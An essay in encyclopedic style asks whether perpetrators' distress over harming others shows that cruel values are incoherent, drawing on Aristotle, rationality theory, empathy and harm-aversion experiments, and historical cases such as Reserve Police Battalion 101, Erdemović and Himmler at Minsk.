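# Does distress over harming others show that cruel values are incoherent?

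## The argument from distress to incoherence, step by step

Distress over harming is unpleasant feeling or bodily stress that comes from hurting someone, whether during the act or years afterwards. People who hurt or kill others often feel it, and some writers have concluded from this that wanting to harm at all is somehow incoherent or irrational. The idea is attractive because it offers a way to criticize a cruel man by showing that the things he already thinks and wants clash, without relying on a moral standard he may not accept.

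Suppose a prison guard wants to hurt a prisoner. One night he beats the man, and it sickens him. His hands shake, he vomits, and he cannot eat before his next shift. The example leaves open what about the beating sickens him and whether he thinks he did anything wrong.

The argument that runs from his sickness to his incoherence has five steps:

1. Harming others often distresses the people who do it.
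2. The distress shows that they have a motive opposed to harming.
3. An agent with opposed motives is incoherent.
4. Giving up the harmful motive removes the incoherence.
5. So cruel values are incoherent.

In step 1, the guard has a harmful motive, which is a desire that another person suffer or be harmed, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. According to step 2, his nausea reveals a second motive. This is usually taken to be an empathic motive, a desire that the prisoner not suffer, which comes from feeling for the prisoner. The two motives are opposed because the guard cannot satisfy both. Their opposition alone does not settle whether it is irrational to have both, so step 3 adds the claim that it is. According to step 4, the guard should stop wanting to hurt the prisoner and keep his empathy. The conclusion then extends to anyone who has the suffering of others as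 a settled aim, rather than as a wish in a flash of temper.

This step-by-step argument is a reconstruction. Older versions combine the steps or stop before the conclusion. Plato described the unjust soul as at war with itself, and Schopenhauer later treated the remorse of the wicked as a dim awareness that tormentor and victim are fundamentally one being. Aristotle's version is short and includes most of the steps.

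### Aristotle on the bad person's regret

Aristotle's discussion of the bad person in Book 9 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* starts from friendship. A friend wishes you well for your own sake, wants you to go on existing, likes spending time with you, shares your tastes, and grieves and rejoices when you do. In chapter 4, Aristotle claims that a good person relates to himself in all these ways. Such a person wants the same things with his whole soul. He enjoys his own company because his memories are pleasant, his hopes are good, and he has almost nothing to regret.

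Aristotle thinks bad people have divided souls, with an appetite for one thing and a reasonable desire for another. Those who have done many terrible things, he says, sometimes shrink from life and kill themselves. The wicked look for company because, when they are alone, they remember what they have done and expect to do more of the same. Even if nobody can feel pleasure and pain at the same moment, Aristotle argues, the bad man is soon pained at having been pleased and wishes he had not enjoyed himself. This roughly describes the guard's night, if he got any satisfaction from the beating before he felt sick.

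The passage ends with the line that bad people are full of regret, though translators disagree on the last word. WIST, a website that collects quotations, lists "remorse" from Chase in 1847, "repentance" from Ross in 1908, and Rackham's 1934 version, in which the bad are always changing their minds. A man can change his mind without distress, but the lines around this one are about grief and pain in every version, so Aristotle's bad man does seem to suffer over what he has done, which is step 1.

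Aristotle's passage also contains step 2, but with a different opposing motive. Solis, in *Curable and Incurable Vice in Aristotle*, identifies the two sides of the conflict as appetite and wish. Appetite pursues what is pleasant, while wish, in Aristotle's technical sense, is a rational desire for something the agent takes to be good. When the bad man holds back from some pleasure, appetite is the part of him that grieves and wish is the part that is glad. His own idea of what would be good for him therefore opposes his wickedness. Aristotle does not mention pity for the victims anywhere in the chapter. A guard who fit his description would be sick at what he has made of his life, but he need not be distressed by the prisoner's pain.

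Something like step 3 follows, because Aristotle treats the divided soul as a defect and measures it against the good person's harmony. He describes the defect as misery and a lack of any friendship with oneself, not as a fault in reasoning. His counterpart to step 4 is stronger than the modern one. He writes that we should strain every nerve to avoid wickedness, since being good is the only way to be a friend to oneself. Step 5 is missing, since Aristotle concludes only that a wicked life is wretched, and a wretched life need not be incoherent.

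Scholars dispute how widely he meant even the first step to hold, because Book VII of the same work describes another kind of bad person. There Aristotle separates vice from akrasia, which is acting or intending against one's own judgement of what one ought to do. The akratic man gives in to a passion and regrets it afterwards, while the vicious man acts on his convictions without regret. Aristotle compares akrasia to epilepsy, which comes in fits, and vice to a chronic disease such as dropsy. Roochnik (2007), in *Aristotle's Account of the Vicious*, illustrates the vicious type with a man who hits someone on a mild urge, or on no urge at all, because he sees nothing wrong with assault. He feels no inner conflict and is calm afterwards. Annas (2023) draws the same distinction for cruelty, between a person who does something cruel without conflict or regret and one who experiences the cruel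 act as a lapse.

Scholars have tried to reconcile the two books in several ways. Thomas Brickhouse proposed that the vicious man starts out as a methodical pleasure-seeker, but his appetites outgrow his planning and he comes to regret losing control. Roochnik objects that the self-hatred in Book IX is far too violent to be mere annoyance at being bad at vice. He concludes that the two accounts are inconsistent but excuses Aristotle because each captures a way people really experience the wicked. Solis thinks Aristotle had two kinds of people in mind, the curable, who feel regret, and the incurable, who do not. If Solis is right, Aristotle never held that all bad people suffer over what they do, and the argument in Book IX is about the curable.

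### What the guard feels, wants, prefers, intends and judges

Aristotle distinguishes the akratic person from the vicious person by what each judges he ought to do. Judgement is one of several states that people run together in ordinary talk of "wanting" and "feeling". Keeping these states separate helps here because the five-step argument starts from a feeling and ends with a conclusion about values.

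The guard's nausea is a passing feeling, while a desire lasts longer, and philosophers disagree about what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out the most widely held theory along with its rivals. On that theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The guard then desires that the prisoner not suffer if he is in some degree disposed to spare him, even if a stronger disposition always wins. On a rival theory, to desire something is to be disposed to enjoy its seeming to be so and to dislike its seeming not to be. If the sight of the prisoner in pain is what sickens the guard, then on this second theory his sickness is already the mark of a desire that the prisoner not be in pain, which is why the move from distress to motive in step 2 can look short. Mixed theories treat a desire as a bundle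 of tendencies to act, feel, think and attend in certain ways, and a person has the desire if he has enough of these tendencies.

Both of the guard's desires are pro tanto, meaning that each counts towards an option but can be outweighed. For example, the wish for another hour in bed counts towards staying there but is usually outweighed. On the action-based theory, the stronger of two desires is the one the agent would act on if he could satisfy either but not both, other things being equal.

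When the guard wants something on balance, he has a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a comparative evaluation, so unlike a desire, which can have a single object, it always ranks at least two. If the guard prefers, all things considered, beating the prisoner to leaving him alone, then he does not also prefer leaving him alone to beating him. Logicians usually count this asymmetry as part of what "prefer" means. The guard can still have some desire to do each.

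Preferring to beat the prisoner is also not the same as intending to. Michael Bratman, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses, argues that even a person's strongest desire falls short of an intention, because it need not commit him to anything. An intention controls conduct. The agent tends not to reconsider it, and it leads him to think about means. For years, a guard may want above all to hurt the prisoner without planning how, but once he intends to do it on Thursday, he finds out who else is on duty that day and swaps a shift.

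The guard also has a judgement about what he ought to do, which may differ from his intention. Donald Davidson identified an intention with an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable, but few philosophers have followed him, partly because people seem able to judge one way and intend another. The standard example is a smoker who concludes that he ought to quit and decides to carry on smoking. If the guard thinks he ought to leave the prisoner alone but beats him anyway, he is like the smoker, and his distress may be distress at the lapse. But suppose the guard is convinced that the prisoner deserves the beating and that he ought to be the one to deliver it. He does what he thinks is right and is still sick. This is not akrasia, since he acted on his judgement. He does not fit either of Annas's two types, because he is too conflicted to be the vicious person and has no lapse to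 regret.

### Two ways of being irrational

"Incoherent" and "irrational" also need fixing, because people use them for two quite different complaints.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), by Benjamin Kiesewetter and Alex Worsnip, gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate but also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will think the second belief is the sound one, an anarcho-capitalist will think the first is, and someone with no views on taxation will not know. All of them can agree that holding both beliefs is incoherent.

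For comparison, a baseball fan might believe that the Orioles will win today because she overrates her evidence, which doesn't support that prediction. Nothing else she believes conflicts with it, so an observer could examine all her beliefs without finding a conflict. To find her mistake, the observer would have to judge how strongly the evidence supports the prediction.

Ravi fails in structural rationality, which requires one's attitudes to fit together, whatever they are about. This failure is called incoherence. The fan fails in substantive rationality, which requires responding correctly to the reasons one has, not to every reason there is. In an example from John Broome, Lois is about to eat fish that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. The salmonella is an excellent reason not to eat the fish, but Lois does not have that reason in the relevant sense, so she is not irrational if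 she eats it.

According to Kiesewetter and Worsnip, structural irrationality typically lies in a combination of attitudes rather than in any one of them. An observer can identify it without knowing the agent's circumstances, and largely without considering what the attitudes are about, since believing something and also believing its opposite is a fault on any subject. Intentions can be involved too. Someone is incoherent if he intends to go to medical school and believes that he must take the entrance exam to get in, but does not intend to take it. On most accounts, an akratic person, who does not intend to do what he believes he ought to do, is also incoherent, and so is someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Some combinations involving emotions may be incoherent as well, such as hoping for what one believes to be bad, though philosophers have studied these very little.

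Not everyone accepts the division. T. M. Scanlon and Broome use the word "rationality" only for the structural kind. Kiesewetter instead tries to explain incoherence through reasons. On his view, a person is incoherent when they hold a set of attitudes of which at least one must be badly supported, whatever their situation. In a common counterexample, you have enough reason to go to the supermarket but no obligation to, and you know that to go you would have to get on your bike now. Your reasons allow you to intend to go, and they also allow you not to intend to get on the bike, but doing both still looks incoherent.

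Critics can bring either complaint against the guard. The substantive complaint is that the prisoner's pain was a reason not to hit him, and the guard knew about the pain but hit him anyway. This complaint does not depend on the guard's distress, so it would apply equally to a colleague who beat a prisoner and felt no distress. The structural complaint requires the guard's harmful motive to clash with something else in his mind, which is supposed to be his distress. Steps 3 and 5 are structural claims, so anyone who accepts them can call the guard incoherent without first settling whether the prisoner's pain matters, just as the anarcho-capitalist and the left-liberal can agree about Ravi.

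The first two steps, that harming others often distresses people and that the distress comes from a motive against harming, are factual claims. A psychologist could investigate them by interviewing guards, recording their heart rates, or watching what they do when offered a way out of the next beating. Steps 3 and 4, that certain motives do not fit together and that the person should drop the harmful one, are claims about rationality. Two psychologists could disagree about both even if they agreed on everything this guard felt, wanted and did that night.

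## What causes distress in someone who harms

Many things about the beating could have made the guard nauseous, so his nausea need not have come from a motive opposed to harming, although step 2 of the argument assumes it did. He may have recoiled from swinging at a man's face, or from the man's screams. The blood may have sickened him, in which case his own nosebleed might have made him just as sick. He may have feared being reported. Or he may have felt guilty, which would mean that he thought he had done something wrong.

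Several of these reactions could disappear while the beatings continued. A guard who is squeamish about blood could hit the prisoner without drawing any, and one who fears punishment could be reassured by a superior who promises to ignore the beatings. Neither has to want the prisoner to suffer less. A guard who feels guilty does object to the beating itself, but he can feel guilty about breaking the rules of his job without feeling anything for the prisoner. Step 2 therefore depends on what caused the distress, and psychologists have separated some of the causes in the laboratory.

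### Stress at a harmless act

In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) tested whether a violent act is stressful even when it hurts nobody. They divided 108 young adults into three groups. The first group performed five pretend acts of violence. They hit a research assistant's shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a metal replica handgun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. The second group watched someone else do these things. The third made similar but nonviolent movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf.

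Before each act, the experimenter described it and stressed that it was pretend and would harm no one. Participants then spent a minute thinking about the act, and those who would perform it held the hammer or gun while they waited. Afterwards they sat quietly for another minute.

The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which is how strongly the blood vessels resist blood flow. They calculated it by dividing average blood pressure by the heart's output and multiplying by 80. It rises when vessels tighten, as they do in unpleasant kinds of stress. In the minute before an act, resistance rose above its resting level by an average of 75 in people about to perform the violence, 34 in people about to watch it, and 29 in the harmless group. In the minute afterwards, it averaged 47 above the resting level in those who had performed the violence, 10 above in those who had watched, and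 28 below in the harmless group. The people assigned to perform the violence already showed a larger rise before the first act, when nobody had yet done or seen anything. The averages then were about 90, 31 and 30.

Individuals varied widely around these averages, and the difference between performing and watching was barely statistically significant. The researchers had no usable physiological data for 33 people because of faulty equipment, experimenters' mistakes or implausible readings. They also excluded one person who declined to perform any of the actions and who may have been the most averse of all.

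Since the participants knew that the gun was fake, their stress did not come from believing they were hurting someone, but it could have come from imagining it. Cushman and colleagues reply that the people watching could imagine the injury just as easily, yet they reacted less. This is a good reply to the idea that the stress was all sympathy for an imagined victim, but a weaker one to other explanations, because someone who holds the gun can also imagine being to blame, or feel awkward about pointing it at a stranger. The two groups also reported equally bad moods afterwards, even though their blood vessels had reacted differently.

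In a companion study, the same researchers used the same measure to record stress in people counting backwards in sevens. If someone's blood vessels tighten during subtraction, the cause presumably isn't concern for another person. The measure detects stress whatever its cause, and only the comparison between groups links that stress to violence.

A theory from the psychologist R. J. R. Blair could explain why a harmless act is stressful. He proposed that people have an inborn aversion to signs of distress in others, such as crying. When a child pushes another child and makes him cry, pushing becomes unpleasant by association, and eventually even the thought of it is unpleasant. On this account, people must respond to others' pain to learn the aversion, but not to feel it later. The guard could have learned as a boy to flinch from hitting people and still flinch as an adult without thinking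 about the prisoner.

*Aversive for Me, Wrong for You* (Miller and Cushman, 2013) describes an experiment that fits Blair's proposal. Participants prepared to carry out pretend attacks in either the usual way or an odd one, such as pulling a gun's trigger with a string or using a rope and pulley to drop a hammer on someone's foot. The imagined injury was the same, but blood pressure rose more before the usual versions. The target also matters, since few people mind stabbing a watermelon.

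If the aversion depends on how an act looks and feels, it can also be missing when the harm is real. Cushman and colleagues give the example of signing a torture order, which feels like signing anything else. *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, a 2026 experiment on killing insects, found that people who killed at a distance felt less bad about it than people who were close by, although they did not kill significantly more.

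### Aversion to acts and aversion to outcomes

Most real violence combines an unpleasant act with an unpleasant outcome, so it is hard to tell which of the two upsets a person. *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?* (Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman, 2014) separates them with a questionnaire in which people rate, from 1 to 7, how much different situations would upset them. Some items describe violent acts that hurt no one, such as stabbing a fellow actor in the neck with a retractable stage knife. Others describe pain that the person only witnesses, such as seeing someone step on broken glass.

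Among 330 people, those more bothered by the act with the stage knife also tended to be more bothered by the pain from the broken glass, with a correlation of .64. In a second sample of 93, the correlation was .54. These results fit Blair's view that people learn their aversion to the act from their aversion to the pain. But each score accounts for only about 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the other, so many people could hate the act and be fairly calm about the pain, or the reverse.

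The two aversions also relate differently to moral judgement. In a third experiment by Miller and colleagues, 73 people answered only items about acts and another 73 answered only items about outcomes, hidden among unrelated questions. Both groups then judged how wrong it would be to harm one person in order to save several. Aversion to acts correlated with harsher judgements at .49, while aversion to outcomes correlated at only .15, which could easily be chance. Miller and Cushman point out that somebody suffers in these dilemmas whichever option one takes, so disliking suffering may not favour either. The weak correlation therefore does not show that victims' pain hardly matters to people.

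They removed that complication by asking about mercy killing, where only one person comes to harm. One group rated how upsetting it would be to act out 23 methods of killing on a film set, from giving pills to firing a shotgun. A second group rated how much suffering each method would really cause, and a third rated how wrong it would be to use it on a dying person who had requested it. The ratings of upset and suffering were not significantly correlated. Each predicted how wrong people thought a method was, and together they accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in the wrongness ratings.

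These people were all answering questionnaires, and none had just hurt anyone. Still, if the two aversions can be this separate, the guard could have been sickened only by what his own arm was doing. He would then have a reason to want a different way of hurting the prisoner, which does not seem like the beginning of mercy.

### Helping the victim or leaving the room

Suppose instead that the prisoner's pain sickened him. His reaction could still be of two kinds, which the psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades trying to separate. Empathic concern is feeling for the other person, such as sympathy or tenderness, and it makes someone want to relieve that person's suffering. Personal distress is alarm or upset at the other's suffering, and it makes someone want to relieve their own discomfort. Both can lead someone to help, because ending the victim's pain also ends the discomfort of watching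 it.

Batson's solution was to let some witnesses leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes a 1981 experiment in which students watched a recording of an accomplice, Elaine, appearing to receive electric shocks at random intervals. They believed that she was another student and that the broadcast was live. Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the watching student to take her place. Some students knew that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more rounds, while others knew they could leave. Batson also varied how much the students felt for Elaine by showing them a questionnaire in which her values and interests were either very similar to their own or very different.

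If feeling for Elaine only makes it unpleasant to watch her, students who feel for her should leave when they can. If they want her to stop suffering, leaving doesn't achieve that. Students with little in common with Elaine helped less when it was easy to leave, but those who resembled her were willing to take the shocks for her even when they were free to go.

Batson found the same pattern in further experiments, except when he told students that the shocks would be clearly painful. Then even those who felt for the victim tended to help less if they could escape. This is consistent with a desire for someone else's relief that other desires can outweigh.

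One objection is that people can leave the room and still remember what they saw. A student who expects to keep worrying about Elaine might take the shocks in her place to avoid that worry. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people expected to stop thinking about the victim. Empathy was still associated with helping when people expected this to be easy.

Fear of disapproval is another possible motive. In a 1986 experiment, students read notes from a lonely newcomer called Janet and could volunteer to spend time with her. Some believed that nobody would know if they refused, while others knew that both Janet and the experimenter would find out. Students who had tried to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than the other students, whether or not anyone would know if they refused.

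These results have held up reasonably well. In a 2018 online study of 680 people, McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed the link between empathy and helping, although the link does not show why empathic people help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists explanations that nobody has ruled out. For example, students who believe in an all-knowing God may think no refusal is secret, and others may help just to follow a social norm. So Batson has made it likely, but not certain, that some people want a stranger's suffering to end for the stranger's sake.

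For the guard, personal distress and empathic concern differ in what would satisfy them. Personal distress goes away once he no longer has to see or hear the prisoner, so he could put a hood on the man or wait outside while a colleague does the beating. He can satisfy both his desire to escape the distress and his harmful motive, so the two aren't opposed in the sense that step 3 needs. But if he feels empathic concern, he wants the prisoner not to suffer, and a beating two corridors away frustrates that desire as much as one he gives himself.

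The same ambiguity appears in animals. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which rats chose between two levers that both delivered food. They came to avoid the lever that also shocked a neighbouring rat, but less so when it delivered three pellets instead of one. A rat that avoids the lever may want its neighbour to be safe, or it may just dislike the squealing.

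Bodily signs of stress don't show that someone feels empathic concern either, and they may even be slight evidence against it. According to the review *(State) empathy* (2025), personal distress tends to bring stress, physical arousal and a wish to withdraw, and one recent experiment found that people with higher arousal reported less empathy. If that finding is sound, the guard's shaking hands are weak evidence that he was thinking of the prisoner.

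The students in Batson's experiments were also bystanders who had not caused Elaine's pain, so the results cannot show how often a person who did cause it would feel concern and how often he would only want to stop feeling terrible.

### What people pay to spare a stranger

The best evidence about people who do cause the pain comes from choices in which reducing it costs them money. *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) measured how much money people would give up to reduce the number of painful electric shocks that they or an anonymous stranger received. In each trial, a person chose between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The chooser always kept the money, but in half the trials the stranger received the shocks.

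Most people gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that they would pay an average of £8 to prevent 20 shocks to the stranger and £4 to prevent 20 shocks to themselves. They wanted about 50p for each extra shock to the stranger and 30p for each extra shock to themselves.

Researchers describe such choices with a simple formula, which Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, also use:

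ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money in the more painful option, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ (kappa) is the weight the person gives to shocks relative to money. The person takes the more painful option when ΔV is above zero, that is, when the money per extra shock is more than κ/(1 − κ). With money in pounds, a threshold of 50p per shock corresponds to a κ of about 0.33, and 30p to about 0.23. The formula has no term for the person's reasons for giving weight to shocks to someone else.

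Some of the results suggest that concern for the stranger was probably not the whole reason. Crockett's volunteers could give part of their winnings to charity at the end, and on average they gave only 20 percent. They seem to have cared more about not hurting someone than about other people's welfare in general. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (2017) confirmed that people forgo money to spare others pain, but also found that they were very unwilling to accept pain for another person's benefit.

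Zhang and colleagues found that the preference also depends on how the choice is framed. Their 80 participants each made 240 choices. When the more painful option earned extra money, people were more careful with the stranger than with themselves, as in Crockett's experiment. When it reduced a loss, the difference vanished, although a shock hurts the stranger just as much in either case. In a second experiment, a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin restored the difference, and people who had taken it were more likely to see the task as harming others. These results fit a dislike of being the one who does harm, which is close to guilt, at least as well as they fit sympathy.

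In *The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others* (2022), people bid money to reduce pain. They bid an average of 8.1 units for themselves, 9.3 for a romantic partner and 9.5 for a stranger. If tenderness had driven the bids, we would expect people to have bid clearly more for partners than for strangers.

Some evidence, however, suggests that people avoid harming others at least partly out of concern for them. *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior* (2025) found in an experiment that people put as much physical effort into reducing a stranger's pain as into reducing their own. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia* (2025) found that dementia patients who were less averse to harming others also had less empathic concern, while aversion to harming themselves was not significantly linked to it.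 This correlation is consistent with concern for others being part of the motive, though the sample was small and there could be other causes.

People can also pay to avoid harming others and still do a lot of harm. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity in Multiple Domains* (2020) repeated the task with imaginary shocks. People chose the gentler option in 46 percent of trials when a stranger would take the shocks, and in 37 percent when they would take the shocks themselves. They were more averse to hurting the stranger than themselves, but they still took the money more than half the time.

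### A nurse and a guard

A nurse may have to clean a child's burns to prevent infection, even though the child screams throughout. Afterwards, the nurse may find that her hands are shaking and she can't eat her lunch.

The woman cleaning a child's burns has the same symptoms as the guard, and measuring the resistance of their blood vessels might give the same reading for both. Every cause that could explain his sickness could also explain hers. She may dislike scrubbing raw skin, be unable to bear the noise, or feel deeply sorry for the child. If she does feel sorry, she has an empathic motive that opposes what she is doing, which is what step 2 attributes to the guard. Yet she did nothing wrong, and telling her to give up cleaning burns because it distresses her would be bad advice.

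The nurse and the guard differ in what they want from the pain. If a new anaesthetic let the nurse clean the wound painlessly, she would use it at once. A guard who wants the prisoner to suffer for its own sake would not use it, because it would remove the suffering he wants. A guard who beats a prisoner to get a name out of him would accept the name without the beating, so he, like the nurse, treats the pain as a means. He and the nurse still differ in what the pain is for and in whether anything justifies inflicting it, and neither of them can learn those things from how sick they feel.

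The guard's nausea is still evidence that the night went against some desire of his, but it doesn't show whether he wanted the prisoner to be spared, the noise to stop, or someone else to do the beating. To find out, someone would have to change his circumstances and watch what he does. If a colleague offers to take over the beatings, a guard who feels only personal distress will accept with relief. If the guard is given a secret chance to stop the beatings altogether by giving up a week's pay, and he takes it, he probably cares what happens to the prisoner.

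## What perpetrators' distress leads to, and perpetrators who feel none

Something close to this test took place in July 1942 outside the Polish village of Józefów. Major Wilhelm Trapp, in tears, told about 500 German policemen that they had to shoot the Jews who lived there. He said anyone who did not feel up to it could step out, and about a dozen men did. Unlike the guard, anyone who accepted this offer had to do so in front of his comrades.

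The policemen belonged to Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of mostly working-class conscripts from Hamburg with an average age of about 39. In *Ordinary Men*, first published in 1992, the historian Christopher Browning (2024) pieced together what they did from the post-war interrogations of 210 of them. At Józefów each policeman walked into the forest beside his victim, made the victim lie down, and fired at close range. Many aimed at the skull instead of the neck and were covered in blood and brain matter. That evening, Browning told the Psychiatry Podcast, almost nobody ate and the men drank heavily. One said he would go crazy if he had to do it again.

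Józefów fits step 1, that harming others often distresses the people who do it, but the distress did not stop most of the men. Trapp's permission to opt out lasted as long as the battalion was in Poland, yet Browning estimates that only 10 to 20 percent of its members did not become killers. The battalion eventually shot 38,000 people and deported another 45,000.

Many of those who asked to stop after killing at least one person gave physical revulsion as their reason. According to the LitCharts study guide to *Ordinary Men*, Browning thinks some may also have had ethical or political objections. In the podcast interview *Nazi Perpetrators and Disgust with Ditte Marie Munch-Jurisic*, the historian Waitman Beorn describes soldiers from his own archival work who said they could not go on shooting but were then happy to guard the victims or march them to the killing site. Battalion 101 later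 left the shooting at the largest massacres to other units, and put many of its victims on trains to Treblinka, where they died out of the policemen's sight. Browning found that the men then felt hardly involved.

Those men behaved as the guard would if he felt only personal distress and a colleague offered to take over the beatings. Browning mentions a few other policemen who had orders to kill but refrained when nobody was monitoring them. They may only have been squeamish, but a man who spares someone in secret is more likely to have an empathic motive than one who vomits and keeps shooting.

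### Three readings of perpetrators' nausea

The philosopher Ditte Marie Munch-Jurisic (2022), in *Perpetrator Disgust*, collected reactions like these from several wars and genocides. She uses "perpetrator disgust" to mean bodily stress responses, including nausea, trembling, crying and fainting, in people who commit atrocities. The responses can occur during the act or many years later, when the person remembers it. She chose the word "disgust" for convenience and leaves open whether each case is really disgust. She told Beorn that only a minority of perpetrators react this way.

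Many scholars interpret the nausea as a moral response. Some think people are born with an instinct against killing, which surfaces when they kill. Others think people acquire the aversion from the society they grow up in. On either account, the sick policeman has sensed that he is doing something wrong, even if he hasn't put it into words. Browning briefly suggests something like this about Battalion 101.

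Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion and concluded that the men were revolted by the gore and the smell, not by moral scruples. He ruled out scruples because he thought ordinary Germans of the time already wanted to be rid of the Jews and so had nothing to overcome. That claim about the men's beliefs needs separate evidence, because their vomiting is equally compatible with his view and Browning's.

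Munch-Jurisic thinks both sides are too quick to generalize. She accepts that some perpetrators felt a moral conflict and that others were only repelled, and she asks what their distress led them to do. In the cases she studied, they mostly looked for ways to get over it, and this usually led to more violence. She calls this the destructive view.

Munch-Jurisic explains this partly by arguing that a man who has just been sick does not know exactly why. He has to interpret the feeling, and his organization supplies an interpretation. Officers may tell him that he is weak, which gives him something to prove. Or they may tell him, as Himmler later told SS leaders at Posen, that his suffering shows he is still decent. He can then think of himself as a kind of victim, forced to do horrible work. Munch-Jurisic cites a commander from Treblinka who told an interviewer after the war that they had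 vomited and cried all winter.

She also draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people are uncomfortable when their actions and beliefs conflict and will change one or the other. A policeman who has shot twenty people cannot undo what he did, and to go on condemning the shootings he would have to condemn himself. It is easier to decide that the victims deserved it, which gives him less reason to refuse next time. Some perpetrators turn the discomfort into rage at the people they are killing.

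All of this could be true even if the nausea has moral content, which matters for step 2. A perpetrator could be sick because he pities his victims and still deal with it by learning to pity them less. But Munch-Jurisic denies that such feelings point in any particular moral direction by themselves. In a summary of the book, she writes that they signal a breach of values a person has absorbed, including values the person doesn't endorse or has forgotten. After her lectures, middle-aged men have told her that they reject homophobia but still feel an involuntary revulsion at the thought of gay sex, which they think is wrong to feel.

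### Erdemović and Congo

Munch-Jurisic opens her book with Dražen Erdemović, a 23-year-old soldier in the Bosnian Serb army. In July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica, his unit shot hundreds of Bosnian Muslim men on a farm near Pilica. She writes that he ran to the bushes that afternoon and vomited. This detail comes from the writer Slavenka Drakulić and does not appear in the sentencing judgment of the United Nations tribunal that tried him (ICTY, *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*, 1998).

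The judgment contains better evidence of what he wanted. Erdemović objected before the first bus arrived and asked the others whether they were normal. His commander told him that if he felt sorry for the prisoners he could line up with them. He later tried to save one man and failed. He had a wife and a baby son, and the judges accepted that the risk to him was real and that he would probably have died if he had refused. They also noted that he went on killing for most of the day. He estimated that he killed about 70 people, and the prosecution thought it might have been as many as 100.

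Later a lieutenant colonel wanted the squad to kill some 500 more prisoners in a nearby hall. This time Erdemović refused. He testified in *The Prosecutor of the Tribunal v. Drazen Erdemovic* (ICTY, 1996) that he had said he was nobody's robot for killing. Several of his comrades now supported him, he recalled, though none had that morning. He drank heavily in the following days. The doctors who first examined him for the tribunal found his post-traumatic stress so severe that he could not stand trial.

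He is an example of step 2, and would be even if he had never been sick, because he said that he did not want to kill and later acted on that reluctance. But he is a poor example of cruel values. He shot people because he feared for his life and his family, and the judges accepted that he took no pleasure in it. His distress came from a conflict between sparing the prisoners and staying alive, which a person can face without having cruel values.

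Anwar Congo is more like the person the argument is meant to criticize. He was a gangster who murdered alleged communists in Indonesia in the 1960s, and nobody prosecuted him. In Joshua Oppenheimer's documentary *The Act of Killing* (2012), he takes the film crew to a rooftop in Medan where he used to kill people, demonstrates how he strangled them with a wire, and dances. Near the end of the film, he returns to the roof at night. As he explains the wire again, he begins to retch repeatedly but brings nothing up.

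Many viewers saw remorse in the rooftop scene. Munch-Jurisic allows that it may have been a moral conflict, but she objects to the idea that it revealed Congo's true self, and she points out that the director chose to put the scene at the end. Congo had switched to strangling people with wire because it was less bloody than his earlier method, so the mess had bothered him in the 1960s, and he responded by finding a cleaner way to kill. Whatever he felt on the roof came more than forty years after he had strangled people there.

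### Himmler at Minsk

Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, is probably the most famous perpetrator said to have vomited. On 15 August 1941 he watched one of his killing squads shoot about a hundred prisoners at Minsk. His deputy Karl Wolff, who was with him, published an account in 1961 in which brain matter splashed onto Himmler, who turned green, wiped his face with shaking hands, and vomited. Wolff later told a journalist working on a British television series that Himmler had swayed and nearly fainted but had not vomited. The Holocaust Historical Society's *Himmler visits Minsk* gives a similar version, in which he heaved but "wasn't actually sick".

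Wolff also changed his account of his own part. At first he said that Himmler had forced him to watch, but in the later version he was the experienced one, trying to talk Himmler out of it. The historian Peter Padfield suspects that Wolff made up the vomiting. Wolff had called their presence at the shooting a coincidence, but Padfield shows that Himmler had planned to inspect it. Witnesses at Wolff's own trial said that Himmler stayed for another round of killing and then gave the men a speech about their duty.

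The shooting itself is not in doubt. Holocaust Controversies (2017), a blog that publishes archival documents, notes that Himmler's appointment diary confirms both the shooting and a visit to a mental asylum. Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, the senior SS commander in the region, said after the war that Himmler then told Arthur Nebe, the head of the killing squad, to find a more humane method than shooting. Bach-Zelewski is not a neutral witness, since he claimed that everyone shot that day was a partisan or had helped the partisans. But experiments in killing asylum patients with explosives and gas followed in Minsk and Mogilev, and the day after the shooting Bach-Zelewski tried to arrange a demonstration of a gas van that another SS unit was already using.

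Scholars often repeat as fact that Himmler vomited. The philosopher Jonathan Glover took it as a case of human responses breaking through, and the psychologist Ervin Staub linked Himmler's unease to a moral conflict. But even if Wolff's first version is true and Himmler did vomit, a desire for the prisoners to live would have been frustrated by gas as much as by bullets. Gas offered relief to the killers, and on Wolff's account it was the killers he felt sorry for when he stood up in his car and told the shooters how hard their task was.

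### Objections to the destructive view

The Himmler and Congo cases fit Munch-Jurisic's thesis, but they may be unusually favourable to it. Critics have complained that she takes most of her cases from organizations like the SS, which worked hard to keep their members killing. Distress was least likely to change anyone's behaviour there, so its failure to do so is weak evidence about what it might lead to elsewhere. Even in those organizations, distress could have been a motive to stop that other motives overpowered.

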